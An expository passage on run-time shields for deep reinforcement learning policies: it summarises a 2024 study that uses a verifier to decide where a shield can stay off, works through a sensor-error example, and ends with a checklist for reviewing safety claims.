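A shield that checks every action can be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to find where the shield can stay off. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. This is unsurprising, since a policy that collides in 0.6% of runs will complete 100 trials without a collision more than half the time.

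In tests by Corsi and colleagues, a full shield prevented all collisions and replaced between 5.3% and 11.0% of the actions, but it made the program 31 to 40 times slower. To reduce this slowdown, they first use sampling to separate input regions that look safe from those that do not. The verifier Marabou then tries to prove that the regions that look safe are safe. The shield stays off where the proof succeeds and runs everywhere else, including in some safe regions that the method groups with unsafe ones to save time.

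In the simpler task, the shield then ran for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. The proofs took about two hours per policy. In the second task, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but the researchers skipped the formal proofs, so the regions without a shield have only a probabilistic guarantee. Where there are proofs, a bug in Marabou could switch the shield off in a region that needs it.

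A sensor error can give both the shield and the policy the wrong state. Suppose policy B runs with a shield that allows any action predicted to keep the cart on the track. The sensor reads 0.93 while the cart is at 0.98. The shield predicts a next position of 0.994 and allows the action, but the cart moves to 1.044, which is off the track. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, the shield has to keep the predicted position at or below 0.95.

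### A checklist for reviewing a safety claim

1. **Region.** Ask for the exact set S, the allowed starting states and the largest disturbance in the check.
2. **Dynamics.** List every contact, switch and saturation, and find out how the proof handles each one.
3. **Bounds.** Ask for the derivation of L and of the model error. Reject a largest observed value in place of a bound.
4. **Probability.** Check whether the stated confidence covers all states and the whole run, or only one state or step at a time.
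5. **Measurement and timing.** Look for margins for sensor error, delay and motion between steps.
6. **Specification.** Evaluate the written condition on known accidents and near misses.
7. **Software.** Compare the deployed file, input scaling, number format and hardware with those in the proof.
8. **Verifier.** Run it on a policy that is known to fail, and compare the smallest slack with the rounding error.
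9. **Run-time protection.** Ask for the proof that a safe action exists at every state where the shield may have to act, and for the longest time that a check can take.
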